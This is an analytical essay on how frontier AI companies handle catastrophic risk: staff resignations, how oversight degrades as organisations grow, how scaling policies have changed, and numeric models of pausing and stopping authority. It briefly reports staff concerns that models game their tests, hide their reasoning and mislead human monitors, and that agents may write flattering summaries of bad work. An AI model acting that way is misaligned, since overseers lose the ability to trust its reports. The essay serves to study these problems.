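On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but admit in private that they are afraid. The State of AI reports that Coxon had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety.

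Two senior colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced models, said more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

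eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes Coxon's fear as structural, because even a careful company could feel pressure to take greater risks to avoid falling behind. Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners.

These statements don't fit the simple selection example, in which a company attracts people who think the danger is small. Anthropic seems to attract people who think the danger is large but believe the company reduces it. Suppose two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if Anthropic builds frontier models. One thinks the risk would be 30% if it didn't, and so has a good reason to join. The other thinks it would be 20%, and will stay away. Only the first will be there when the company considers whether to stop. Polling staff about the size of the danger would therefore miss the belief that selection is most likely to have distorted, which is that Anthropic's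 work reduces the danger.

On 24 November, five days after the listing, Axios published an account based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, many employees doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They worried that training by reward teaches models to game their tests, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared executives would put profit before safety.

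OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company disputed in its reply that many employees have these doubts.

It is unclear how many people share these concerns. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and people who talk to journalists are probably more worried than those who don't, which is another selection effect, this time in the opposite direction. But the sources described behaviour they had seen in tests, and a company can investigate such reports even if few people make them.

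### Whether to stay or leave

Coxon called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. In an essay on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave.

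This advice could make the companies less careful. Suppose a company has 100 senior researchers whose estimates of some risk are spread evenly from 0% to 20%, and the half who put it above 10% oppose going ahead. If the 20 most worried people resign, only 30 of the remaining 80 are opposed, and the average estimate drops from 10% to 8%. The company now has a clear majority for going ahead, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

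People inside can also see unreleased models and sometimes change decisions in ways that outsiders can't. For example, OpenAI's researchers raised concerns that led the company not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In the discussion of Kovařík's essay, the reader who defended employees' motives added that a careful company can use its influence to argue for better policies, and can show that some important precautions are cheap.

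This case depends on the company being better than whatever would replace it, and the difference may be small. eWeek reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C for overall safety in summer 2026. The institute gave both a D+ for their preparations against existential danger.

Whether someone should stay at the company also depends on what they do there. An engineer who makes models more capable speeds up the company every day, but may influence a safety decision only once a year. Someone who investigates alarming test results has a much stronger reason to stay, as long as executives act on the findings. If they don't, staying may mainly help the company look responsible.

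Resigning can bring concerns into public view. Within a day of Coxon's announcement, two senior researchers had told the public how worried they were, which an internal memo would have been unlikely to prompt. But resigning works best when departures are rare enough to be news, and each person can do it only once.

Employees who want neither to quit alone nor to stay quiet could try to get around the collective-action problem with a conditional promise. They would agree to leave, or to stop work on a particular project, only if a certain number of colleagues agreed to do the same. Nobody would have to give up a job for nothing, and the company would risk losing people it couldn't easily replace. OpenAI's staff have shown that they can organise quickly. In November 2023 more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it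 had just dismissed. But keeping the company together also protected the value of their shares, which a promise to stop work for safety's sake would put at risk.

Employees who stay for their influence have a financial reason to overestimate it. They can check by asking whether they would still stay on an ordinary salary, and by writing down which decisions they expect to change in the next year. If they have changed none after a year, they should take the case for leaving more seriously.

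### Recruitment as pressure for safety

Amodei argues that hiring can also push companies towards safety. Many of Anthropic's recruits choose it because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. In his experience, once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

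Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that loses them to a more careful rival has a selfish reason to become more careful itself. The same force drives the selective hiring Kovařík describes, but here it serves a better purpose.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may say what they think employers want to hear. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, so other companies may get a false impression of what attracts recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. He has a more serious reservation about the "race to the top", Amodei's name for the wider strategy of showing that responsible practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them. To have this influence, Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, which encourages its competitors to race too. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices badly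 inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them would justify speeding up the race. He also thinks a company could set an example from second place.

The evidence for Amodei's mechanism is his own recollection, and he has an interest in believing it. The mechanism probably also works better for some practices than others. A rival can publish a safety report or admit outside testers at modest cost, and job candidates can see that it has done so. A long pause in training costs far more, and many of the researchers a company hopes to hire want to work on the newest models.

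Recruitment could even widen the differences between companies. If everyone in the earlier example who put the risk above 10% joined one company and everyone else joined its rival, the average estimate would be 15% at the first and 5% at the second. The second company would have hardly anyone to argue for caution, and its models could cause a catastrophe no matter how careful the first was. Amodei's mechanism therefore reduces the danger only if rivals copy good practices faster than they lose the people who would have insisted on them.

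## What changes as an organisation grows from tens to hundreds of people

People who insist on good practice find it harder to be heard as their company grows. In a group of 20, a worried engineer can explain a problem to everyone over lunch. In a company of 300, the engineer has never met most of the people who need to understand it, and they have little reason to trust a stranger's judgement.

A group of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of people. The table assumes that each manager supervises seven people and that the chief executive tries to talk to everyone for half an hour a week. The last row uses Anthropic's size, as given in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*.

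| People | Possible pairs | Managers between the chief executive and the most junior staff | Hours of conversation a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1 | 10 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 2 | 150 |
| 5,300 | About 14 million | 4 | 2,650 |

A week has only 168 hours, so the chief executive of even the 300-person company has to rely on summaries. Suppose a company of 400 has 343 people who don't manage anyone. Each of them writes a page, and each manager below the chief executive condenses seven pages into one. The 343 pages become 49 and then 7, so the chief executive reads about 2% as many pages as the staff wrote.

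*The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* (2022) models each layer of a company as passing on the most relevant information that the managers above have the attention to absorb. This works only if whoever writes the summary knows in advance what will turn out to be relevant. A detail such as OpenAI's agents using an improvised message board would probably be lost within two rounds of summarising. In the model, direct contact between people more than one level apart reduces the risk that a single manager filters out the wrong thing.

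Shared understanding also declines. Most members of a group of 20 remember why they adopted a rule, but in a company of 300, most people learned the rule without being told the reason for it. Managers who can't follow the work in detail judge it by measures such as the number of tests completed. A leader can therefore improve a small group by talking to its members, but improving a large one mostly requires changing what its managers ask for and reward.

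### Arnold on layers of managers

In *Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, Arnold argues that extra layers of management do harm beyond losing detail. The argument simplifies part of one that Mowshowitz made in the essay series *Immoral Mazes*.

Arnold starts with a company of two people, a chief executive and someone who makes widgets. Both soon find out when they are wrong, because customers stop buying or the widgets come out badly. A manager between them has weaker contact with both kinds of failure. Once there are three layers of managers, those in the middle never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real problem. Their superiors can't easily tell whether they are doing well, so they rely on rough signs of progress, which the managers learn to produce.

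Promotion makes this worse. The managers who care most about advancing tend to advance, and they hire and promote people like themselves. New staff learn from them that the job is to do things that look valuable, and a later generation learns that pretending to do such things is enough. Arnold thinks companies can prevent this much more easily than they can reverse it. Once it has set in, powerful managers benefit from it, and many employees can't tell useful work from work that looks good.

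Well-meaning people can favour their own projects over what the organisation needs. Arnold was building a tool at Spotify to give new employees the right software and permissions, and found that a colleague in another office was building an overlapping one. Each would look more important if their own project grew, and Arnold was struck by how easily justifications came to mind for dropping the colleague's tool. Both kept building for about another year, and neither tool was ever quite finished.

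Arnold concedes that the argument is abstract and lacks data. A manager who had spent a decade at a company that grew from 3,000 to 10,000 people replied that colleagues there mostly did reasonable things, because office politics was too much work, but that they avoided helping the business when it would hurt their own interests. That milder failing could still be serious in an AI company, where a manager who recommends a delay may suffer professionally straight away and never be able to show that the delay prevented anything.

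### What research on hierarchy has found

*Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on whether layers of management block information. The study looked at a European consumer-goods company with about 50,000 employees, where staff submitted ideas online and middle managers decided which ones to send to their superiors. Across 9,765 ideas, managers in steeper hierarchies passed on fewer. Some economists had predicted the opposite, reasoning that managers with more layers above them would pass on more ideas because someone else would catch their mistakes.

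For a given degree of hierarchy, managers in larger business units passed on more ideas, so adding layers of management may do more harm than adding people. But the company had only three main business units, and some other difference between them could explain both results.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky then had 60 students play employees with one or two superiors. The extra superior made students much less willing to pass ideas up when they felt they had little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism mattered far less. The result may not carry over to warnings, because ideas for new products rarely threaten a launch date. If it does, a company that promises not to punish people for raising concerns also needs to show them what happened to those concerns.

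*Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that information gets worse when people send it to someone who also evaluates them. It also predicts that people who could easily find another job will report more accurately, which ought to favour AI companies because their researchers are in high demand. The paper offers no data on either prediction.

Layers of management can distort a company's view even if everyone reports honestly. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) models people in groups of three, with each group passing its majority view to the next level. With 27 people and three rounds of voting, a view held by only 8 can win. This happens when the 8 supporters form majorities of two in four of the nine groups, and those four groups form majorities in two of the three larger groups. Only about one in 1,000 ways of placing the 8 supporters produces this result, but a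 chief executive who sees just the last three votes can't tell that 19 people disagreed.

McCaul also argues that a hierarchy can be too flat. In the model, a large group that acts directly on its majority view overreacts to small errors and swings back and forth. Some layers dampen the swings, but with too many, corrections don't reach the top in time. The result is mathematical, and nobody has measured how many layers are too few or too many for a real company.

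Real companies do seem to benefit from layers of hierarchy. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) used online résumés to estimate the number of layers at more than 3,100 American public companies, and found an average of ten. Companies with more layers were more profitable and had steadier share prices, although they spent more on overheads. They also produced more patents but not better ones, as one would expect if managers reward what is easy to count.

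These are correlations, and perhaps profitable companies can afford more managers. They are still evidence against the strongest version of Arnold's story, in which management layers make a company bad at everything it does. They are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a company sees its profits every quarter and can correct managers who damage them.

### How many priorities a company can have

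In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Arnold disagrees with AI company staff partly about how much priority to give to building a sufficiently reliable organisation. Arnold guesses that staff would put it in their top seven priorities, but thinks it has to be in the top three, or the company will end up causing a catastrophe.

Arnold argues that culture should be one of a company's top three priorities, because a company with ten top priorities will let most of them slide. Culture is especially easy to neglect because it needs constant attention, partly to notice when an effort to improve it has created a subtly wrong culture. It also needs an owner with the chief executive's clear backing. The company needs excellent researchers and other kinds of competence too, so Arnold doesn't put culture first. Arnold admits that the case for "top three" rests on personal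 experience.

The software engineer Dan Luu gives a reason to think that even second place is too low. When Luu joined Microsoft's cloud-computing business, colleagues said the biggest danger was that more large outages would drive customers away. Yet the vice-presidents talked only about moving fast. They feared that if they asked for both speed and reliability, staff would use each as an excuse for failing at the other, and the company would get neither.

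In reply to this worry, Arnold said that a company can communicate only one top priority to its employees, but a small leadership team can hold several. That seems right for decisions the leaders make themselves, such as whether to start a training run, but it fails for decisions they delegate. An on-call engineer with half an hour to decide whether to stop a test will act on the priority the company has communicated. If that priority is speed, the executives' private concern for safety won't help.

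Osmani's *Bias Toward Action* describes Google's partial answer for ordinary software. A team sets a target, such as having its service work 99.9% of the time, and treats the remaining 0.1% (about 43 minutes a month) as an "error budget". The team keeps releasing new features until it has used up the budget, then stops to fix reliability. Staff can then pursue both new features and reliability without arguing about which comes first. The method depends on failures being frequent, measurable and tolerable in small amounts, so an AI company could apply it to minor faults in its monitoring but could not set a budget for catastrophes.

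### Harm that nobody chose

As companies grow, they also replace judgement with procedure. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" when a procedure determines the decision and nobody has to answer for it.

In April 1999, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport from Beijing without import papers. A Dutch government department ordered them destroyed, and airport staff put them through an industrial shredder. The airline, KLM, later called the order unethical but said its employees had been formally correct to obey it. Whoever wrote the rule probably meant it as a threat to make people do their paperwork, and the staff had no authority to overrule a government. Davies thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and then act independently on the hundredth.

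A safety framework could work in the same way. Suppose it requires six tests before a release. The evaluation team reports that the model passed all six, the security team confirms that the safeguards are in place, and an executive signs because both teams have approved. One evaluator saw the model do something strange that none of the tests covered, but the report form had no place to record it. Everyone did their assigned work, but no one was responsible for deciding whether the model was dangerous.

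A group of 20 can make this mistake too, but it is more likely to catch it because the evaluator and the executive know each other. A larger company still needs its procedures because they preserve lessons that no individual remembers and stop people from skipping steps when they are tired.

The engineers who run Gmail are responsible for whether it works, and they may depart from the usual procedures to fix it. After a failure, they write a report that explains the causes without blaming individuals. An AI company could similarly make one named person responsible for judging whether a model is dangerous, with the right to reject it even when it has passed every test. However, unlike Gmail's engineers, who soon learn whether they were right, this person might never find out.

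### Staying small, concentrating decisions or training everyone

Arnold advised founders to stay small until the culture was sound and they knew how to preserve it while growing. The leading companies did the opposite. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* that OpenAI had 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Google DeepMind is a division of a company far larger than either.

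A company that stays small has fewer safety researchers as well as fewer salespeople, and the people it doesn't hire may join a less careful rival. Lee (2022), in *The myth of the flat start‐up*, found that flatter start-ups had better ideas but could fail commercially, because they overwhelmed their few managers and carried out their plans haphazardly. The advice to stay small still makes sense for a new company, or for a new team inside an old one, but a company of 5,000 can't follow it without dismissing most of its staff.

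A large company can instead give decisions about catastrophic risk to a small, well-informed group. A group of ten has only 45 pairs of people, so its members can argue properly and remember each other's reasons, however large the company is. But they depend on everyone else's summaries, may share the same blind spots, and hold a great deal of power. They also can't make the quick decisions that arise during a test at the weekend. They could rely less on summaries by regularly talking to a few junior researchers chosen at random, and by having no say in those researchers' pay or promotion.

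Training everyone would reach the people who make the quick decisions. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on its staff in its latest reported quarter, so it can easily afford the roughly $27 million that one day of everybody's time costs. Growth is a harder problem than cost. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that headcount rose more than fivefold between December 2024 and September 2026. This means that fewer than one in five of today's employees were there in December 2024, and newcomers mostly learn the culture from other newcomers.

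Knowing the risks also doesn't guarantee that people will be careful. One of Arnold's readers described a high-security virus laboratory where staff had to complete about a month of safety training and pass an exam. Some of them still put off replacing the filters in their protective suits, apparently because nothing bad had happened so far.

The companies could combine the last two approaches. Most of their employees never work with a dangerous model, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce in a year as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Anthropic still has about 3,000 technical staff, too many to discuss a decision together. But a company could train the few hundred people who run tests, watch for alarms or control access to models, and teach everyone else little more than whom to call.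 The trained group would still make the major decisions. This arrangement would work at 800 people or 8,000, as long as the number of people in those roles grows more slowly than the company.

AI agents complicate the use of headcount to measure an organisation's size. Ewens and Giroud found that companies cut layers of management after adopting AI, which should bring executives closer to the work. However, Financial Express reports that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's staff worked about six times as many hours as the staff themselves, and 19 times as many in research. An engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Median time in meetings also rose by 20%, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

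At the research ratio, a team of 20 directs as many hours of work as 380 people would do. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell: AI Edition* conjectures that handing work to AI can cause the same drift as adding managers. Agents do leave records of their work, which another AI system can search in full. But agents that have learned to satisfy whoever grades them may learn to write good summaries of bad work, and a team of 20 doesn't have time to check most of the work itself.

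## Rules set in advance and the power to stop

A company that can't check most of its own work can still decide in advance which findings will make it stop. The best time to decide is before a model is ready for release, when nobody yet knows what they would give up by being cautious. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. Testing comes last before a launch, so it shrinks whenever earlier work runs late and the date stays fixed, even if no executive has decided that safety matters less.

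A written rule also means that executives who want to go ahead with a launch must explain why the rule doesn't apply, instead of a worried researcher having to convince them that a danger justifies missing it. Colleagues who have read the rule can tell when the explanation is weak. The drawback is that the people who write a rule know less about the model than those who later apply it, so the rule may require a stop over something harmless or leave out a danger that nobody had imagined.

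### From a test result to a safeguard

The first threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns chemical and biological weapons. Staff start with a scenario in which someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and release a weapon, then test whether the model would give that person significant help. If they conclude that it would, the company must maintain safeguards that include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and rewards for outsiders who find ways past them. The company must also protect the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers.

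Anthropic had to apply an earlier version of this procedure to a real launch in February 2025. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Under the policy already in place, if the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to add stronger safeguards or, if these weren't ready, deliberately weaken the model or postpone its release. Amodei told staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay painful, which suggests that a longer one would be harder to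 accept.

Other thresholds are harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. The current threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is almost exactly double. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI.

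That estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold compares progress in AI capabilities as a whole with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that a steady overall pace doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the company wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. But when some measures put progress above a threshold and others put it below, the result depends on who chooses the measure.

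### Who decides, and who can make an exception

The three leading companies' frameworks have a similar structure, but they differ in how firmly they commit the company to stopping.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies, which review a written argument that the model is safe |
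| Room for exceptions | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. The board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Google may follow its protocols only if other developers adopt similar ones |
| Pausing | Anthropic promises delays only in certain situations involving rivals, but may pause at any time | OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Reviewers must accept the safety argument before release, and before some large-scale internal uses |

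OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. To use it, the company must confirm that the danger has changed, announce publicly that it is lowering its requirements and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would make it harder to use the exception quietly. But OpenAI's leaders would still judge whether the company had met them, usually while losing customers to the rival. A board or trust with the power to overrule executives would matter most then.

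### How promises to pause have changed

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the older policy included a commitment to pause development.

Anthropic made smaller changes first. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a broader argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise needless alarms. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, shortly after finishing one three days late. It said the shorter interval made teams test often when they should have been improving their tests. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not cover theft by sophisticated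 insiders, saying that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

Each of these reasons is defensible, and other revisions added thresholds and new reporting duties. But these three changes all made the rules easier to satisfy, and they were made by the company that has to follow the rules. Setting rules in advance loses much of its value if the company can rewrite them once it is under pressure.

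The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models are containing the danger, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

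Neither promise covers the most dangerous situation, a close race against careless rivals. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Every company has that freedom, so outsiders can't rely on it as they could on a promise. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

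Anthropic's reason is that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped, but every company can say the same of its rivals. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down only if every rival did, which Tech Trenches called "a pledge that never has to be kept". The objection also applies to OpenAI and Google, which have made similar allowances for their rivals.

### When an uncertain alarm justifies stopping

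Whether or not a company has promised to stop, it can use a simple rule to judge whether stopping is worthwhile:

stop if probability of disaster × loss from disaster > cost of waiting

The probability usually has to come from an imperfect test. Suppose 1% of models at some stage of development are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model has about an 8% chance of being dangerous.

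Such an alarm can justify waiting even though it is false eleven times out of twelve. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and waiting would cost $200 million. Going ahead after an alarm has an expected cost of 0.083 × $10 billion, or about $830 million, so the company should wait. It should wait whenever the probability of disaster is above 2%, which is the cost of waiting divided by the cost of the disaster.

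With the same figures, the chance of danger before the test is 1%, and the company should go ahead. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Only an alarm raises it above 2%. The test is useful because its result can change the decision.

A second test can then save the company from a long delay. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second alarm raises the chance of danger to 45%. A clear result brings it back to 1%, and work can resume. Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repeating the first test would be much less informative, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

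Most of the stops this rule recommends will look like mistakes. Eleven times out of twelve, the company will lose $200 million and find nothing wrong. If managers then judge the person who stopped the work by the outcome, the next person will hesitate to follow the rule, even though it is the right one.

The formula also assumes that waiting removes all the danger. If it removes only half, the benefit is half as large. For human extinction, valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a delay costing $10 billion would be worthwhile if it prevented a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction. The company's money therefore matters little, and the disagreement is about whether one company's delay makes the world safer or gives the lead to someone more reckless.

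That depends partly on how much of its lead a company loses. WSOC-TV reports Amodei's view that the American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones therefore have less to learn from, and the gap shrinks by less than the length of the delay. This weakens the argument that any slowdown surrenders the lead to China, but it does much less to address a company's worry about losing ground to American competitors.

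### How many people should be able to stop the work

Stopping authority is the recognised power to halt a training run, a test or a release. A company that gives it to one person depends on that person noticing the danger. Suppose five people hold it, each misses a real danger 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five will miss the danger only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if each wrongly stops safe work 5% of the time, at least one of them will stop it about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

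The company could instead require two or three of the five to agree. The last column of the table gives the average cost per decision of both kinds of mistake, again assuming a 1% chance of danger, a $10 billion disaster and a $200 million delay.

| Who can stop the work | Danger missed | Needless stop | Average cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person acting as sole holder | 40% | 5% | $50 million |
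| Any one of five | 1% | 23% | $46 million |
| Any two of five together | 9% | 2% | $13 million |
| Any three of five together | 32% | 0.1% | $32 million |

Requiring two people to agree to a stop is the best rule here, and it leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than giving the power to one person. But if a disaster would cost more than about $50 billion, the company should accept the needless stops and let any one of the five stop the work.

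It can also make those stops cheaper. Suppose any one person can halt the work for a day, at a cost of $5 million, and a day is long enough for others to find out whether the danger is real. Mistakes then cost only about $2 million per decision, even though the work still stops needlessly 23% of the time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, because it makes a brief pause the default while specialists investigate. As OpenAI's restart in July 2026 shows, restarting should require more people than stopping, because a wrong restart can do lasting damage.

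These figures are too favourable if the five people depend on each other. If they all read the same summary and it omits the danger one time in five, all five will miss at least 20% of dangers. People also pay less attention when they think someone else is watching. If sharing the authority raised each person's chance of missing a danger from 40% to 70%, all five would miss it 17% of the time. That is still better than the 40% for one attentive person, but much worse than the original estimate of 1%.

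The power to report a problem is weaker than the power to stop the work. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports may lead to a stop, but under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and release.

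### Why pausing is hard

Even someone with undisputed authority to halt a project may find it hard to use. In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, Arnold describes the problems facing a manager who does so. The staff sit waiting for instructions, which makes it difficult for the manager to think. Telling them to do nothing demoralises them. If they choose their own work, they may carry on making models more capable without supervision. Finding them something better to do takes time that the manager wanted to spend on the dangerous model.

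Employees who don't know what a pause would mean for them may fear losing their jobs. They may then pressure their managers, perhaps unintentionally, which makes even preparing for a pause awkward. Arnold has seen managers put off a decision they knew was right because every conversation about it was tense. Employees who disagree with a pause can also take what they know to a company that hasn't paused, so Arnold wants researchers at the forefront to understand the danger themselves.

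Two of these problems are largely about planning. A company can decide in advance what each team will do during a pause, tell everyone that their jobs are safe, and rehearse the pause. Departures are harder to prevent, because promising a salary won't change the mind of a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The company could lose the people whose skills would help a rival most.

Arnold also cites a principle from Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, that nobody should trust a "yes" from a process that could never have produced a "no". Suppose a safety review approves every model. A model that had a 1% chance of being dangerous still has a 1% chance afterwards. If the reviewers would instead reject half of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, approval lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

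Reviewers who have never rejected a model may have seen only safe ones, so it helps to ask them what they would have rejected and what the company would have done next. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would discover that the belief was wrong. Such a promise provides little assurance unless the company can name the evidence that would change its mind.

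### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach and again in September, when it also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June that year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

OpenAI's decisions provide little evidence about rules set in advance. An accident prompted its first pause, when the harm was already visible. Its decision on Astra is better evidence, because researchers' concerns were enough to stop a release.

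Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is the most interesting case because no accident prompted it. The company has also tried to solve Arnold's problem of idle staff. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. They have plenty to do. Anthropic is reviewing its training data and the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, and now requires its most sensitive models to run on computers that few people can access. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. People who are good at making models more capable won't all be good at making them safe, but they have no obvious reason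 to fear for their jobs.

Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model implies that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

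The 14-day wait before a new model can be used for research on more capable ones has a larger estimated effect than the one-time pretraining delay, because it recurs with every new model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by 126. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

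Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so any mistakes in it would affect both calculations, and their agreement is weak confirmation. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. On these estimates, Anthropic's measures gain weeks at most. But a pause can do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worth having even if those capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. The 14-day wait also gives people time to study a new model before it influences its successors.

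Tech Trenches objects, more basically, that outsiders can't verify either measure. They have no access to the original schedule and won't see the run begin. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei doesn't say that anyone will check which jobs used the new model or publish a record of them. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something, because a false statement in its prospectus about the delay would carry legal risk.

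Outside inspectors could check the dates and the logs, but they would have trouble checking the decision to resume, because Anthropic has published no test that its security and alignment work must pass. It has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It would have to make that judgement with a training run ready, computers idle and new shareholders watching, which are the conditions a rule set in advance is supposed to avoid. Anthropic could still write down by the end of December what would make it wait longer.

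### Pachocki's common limits

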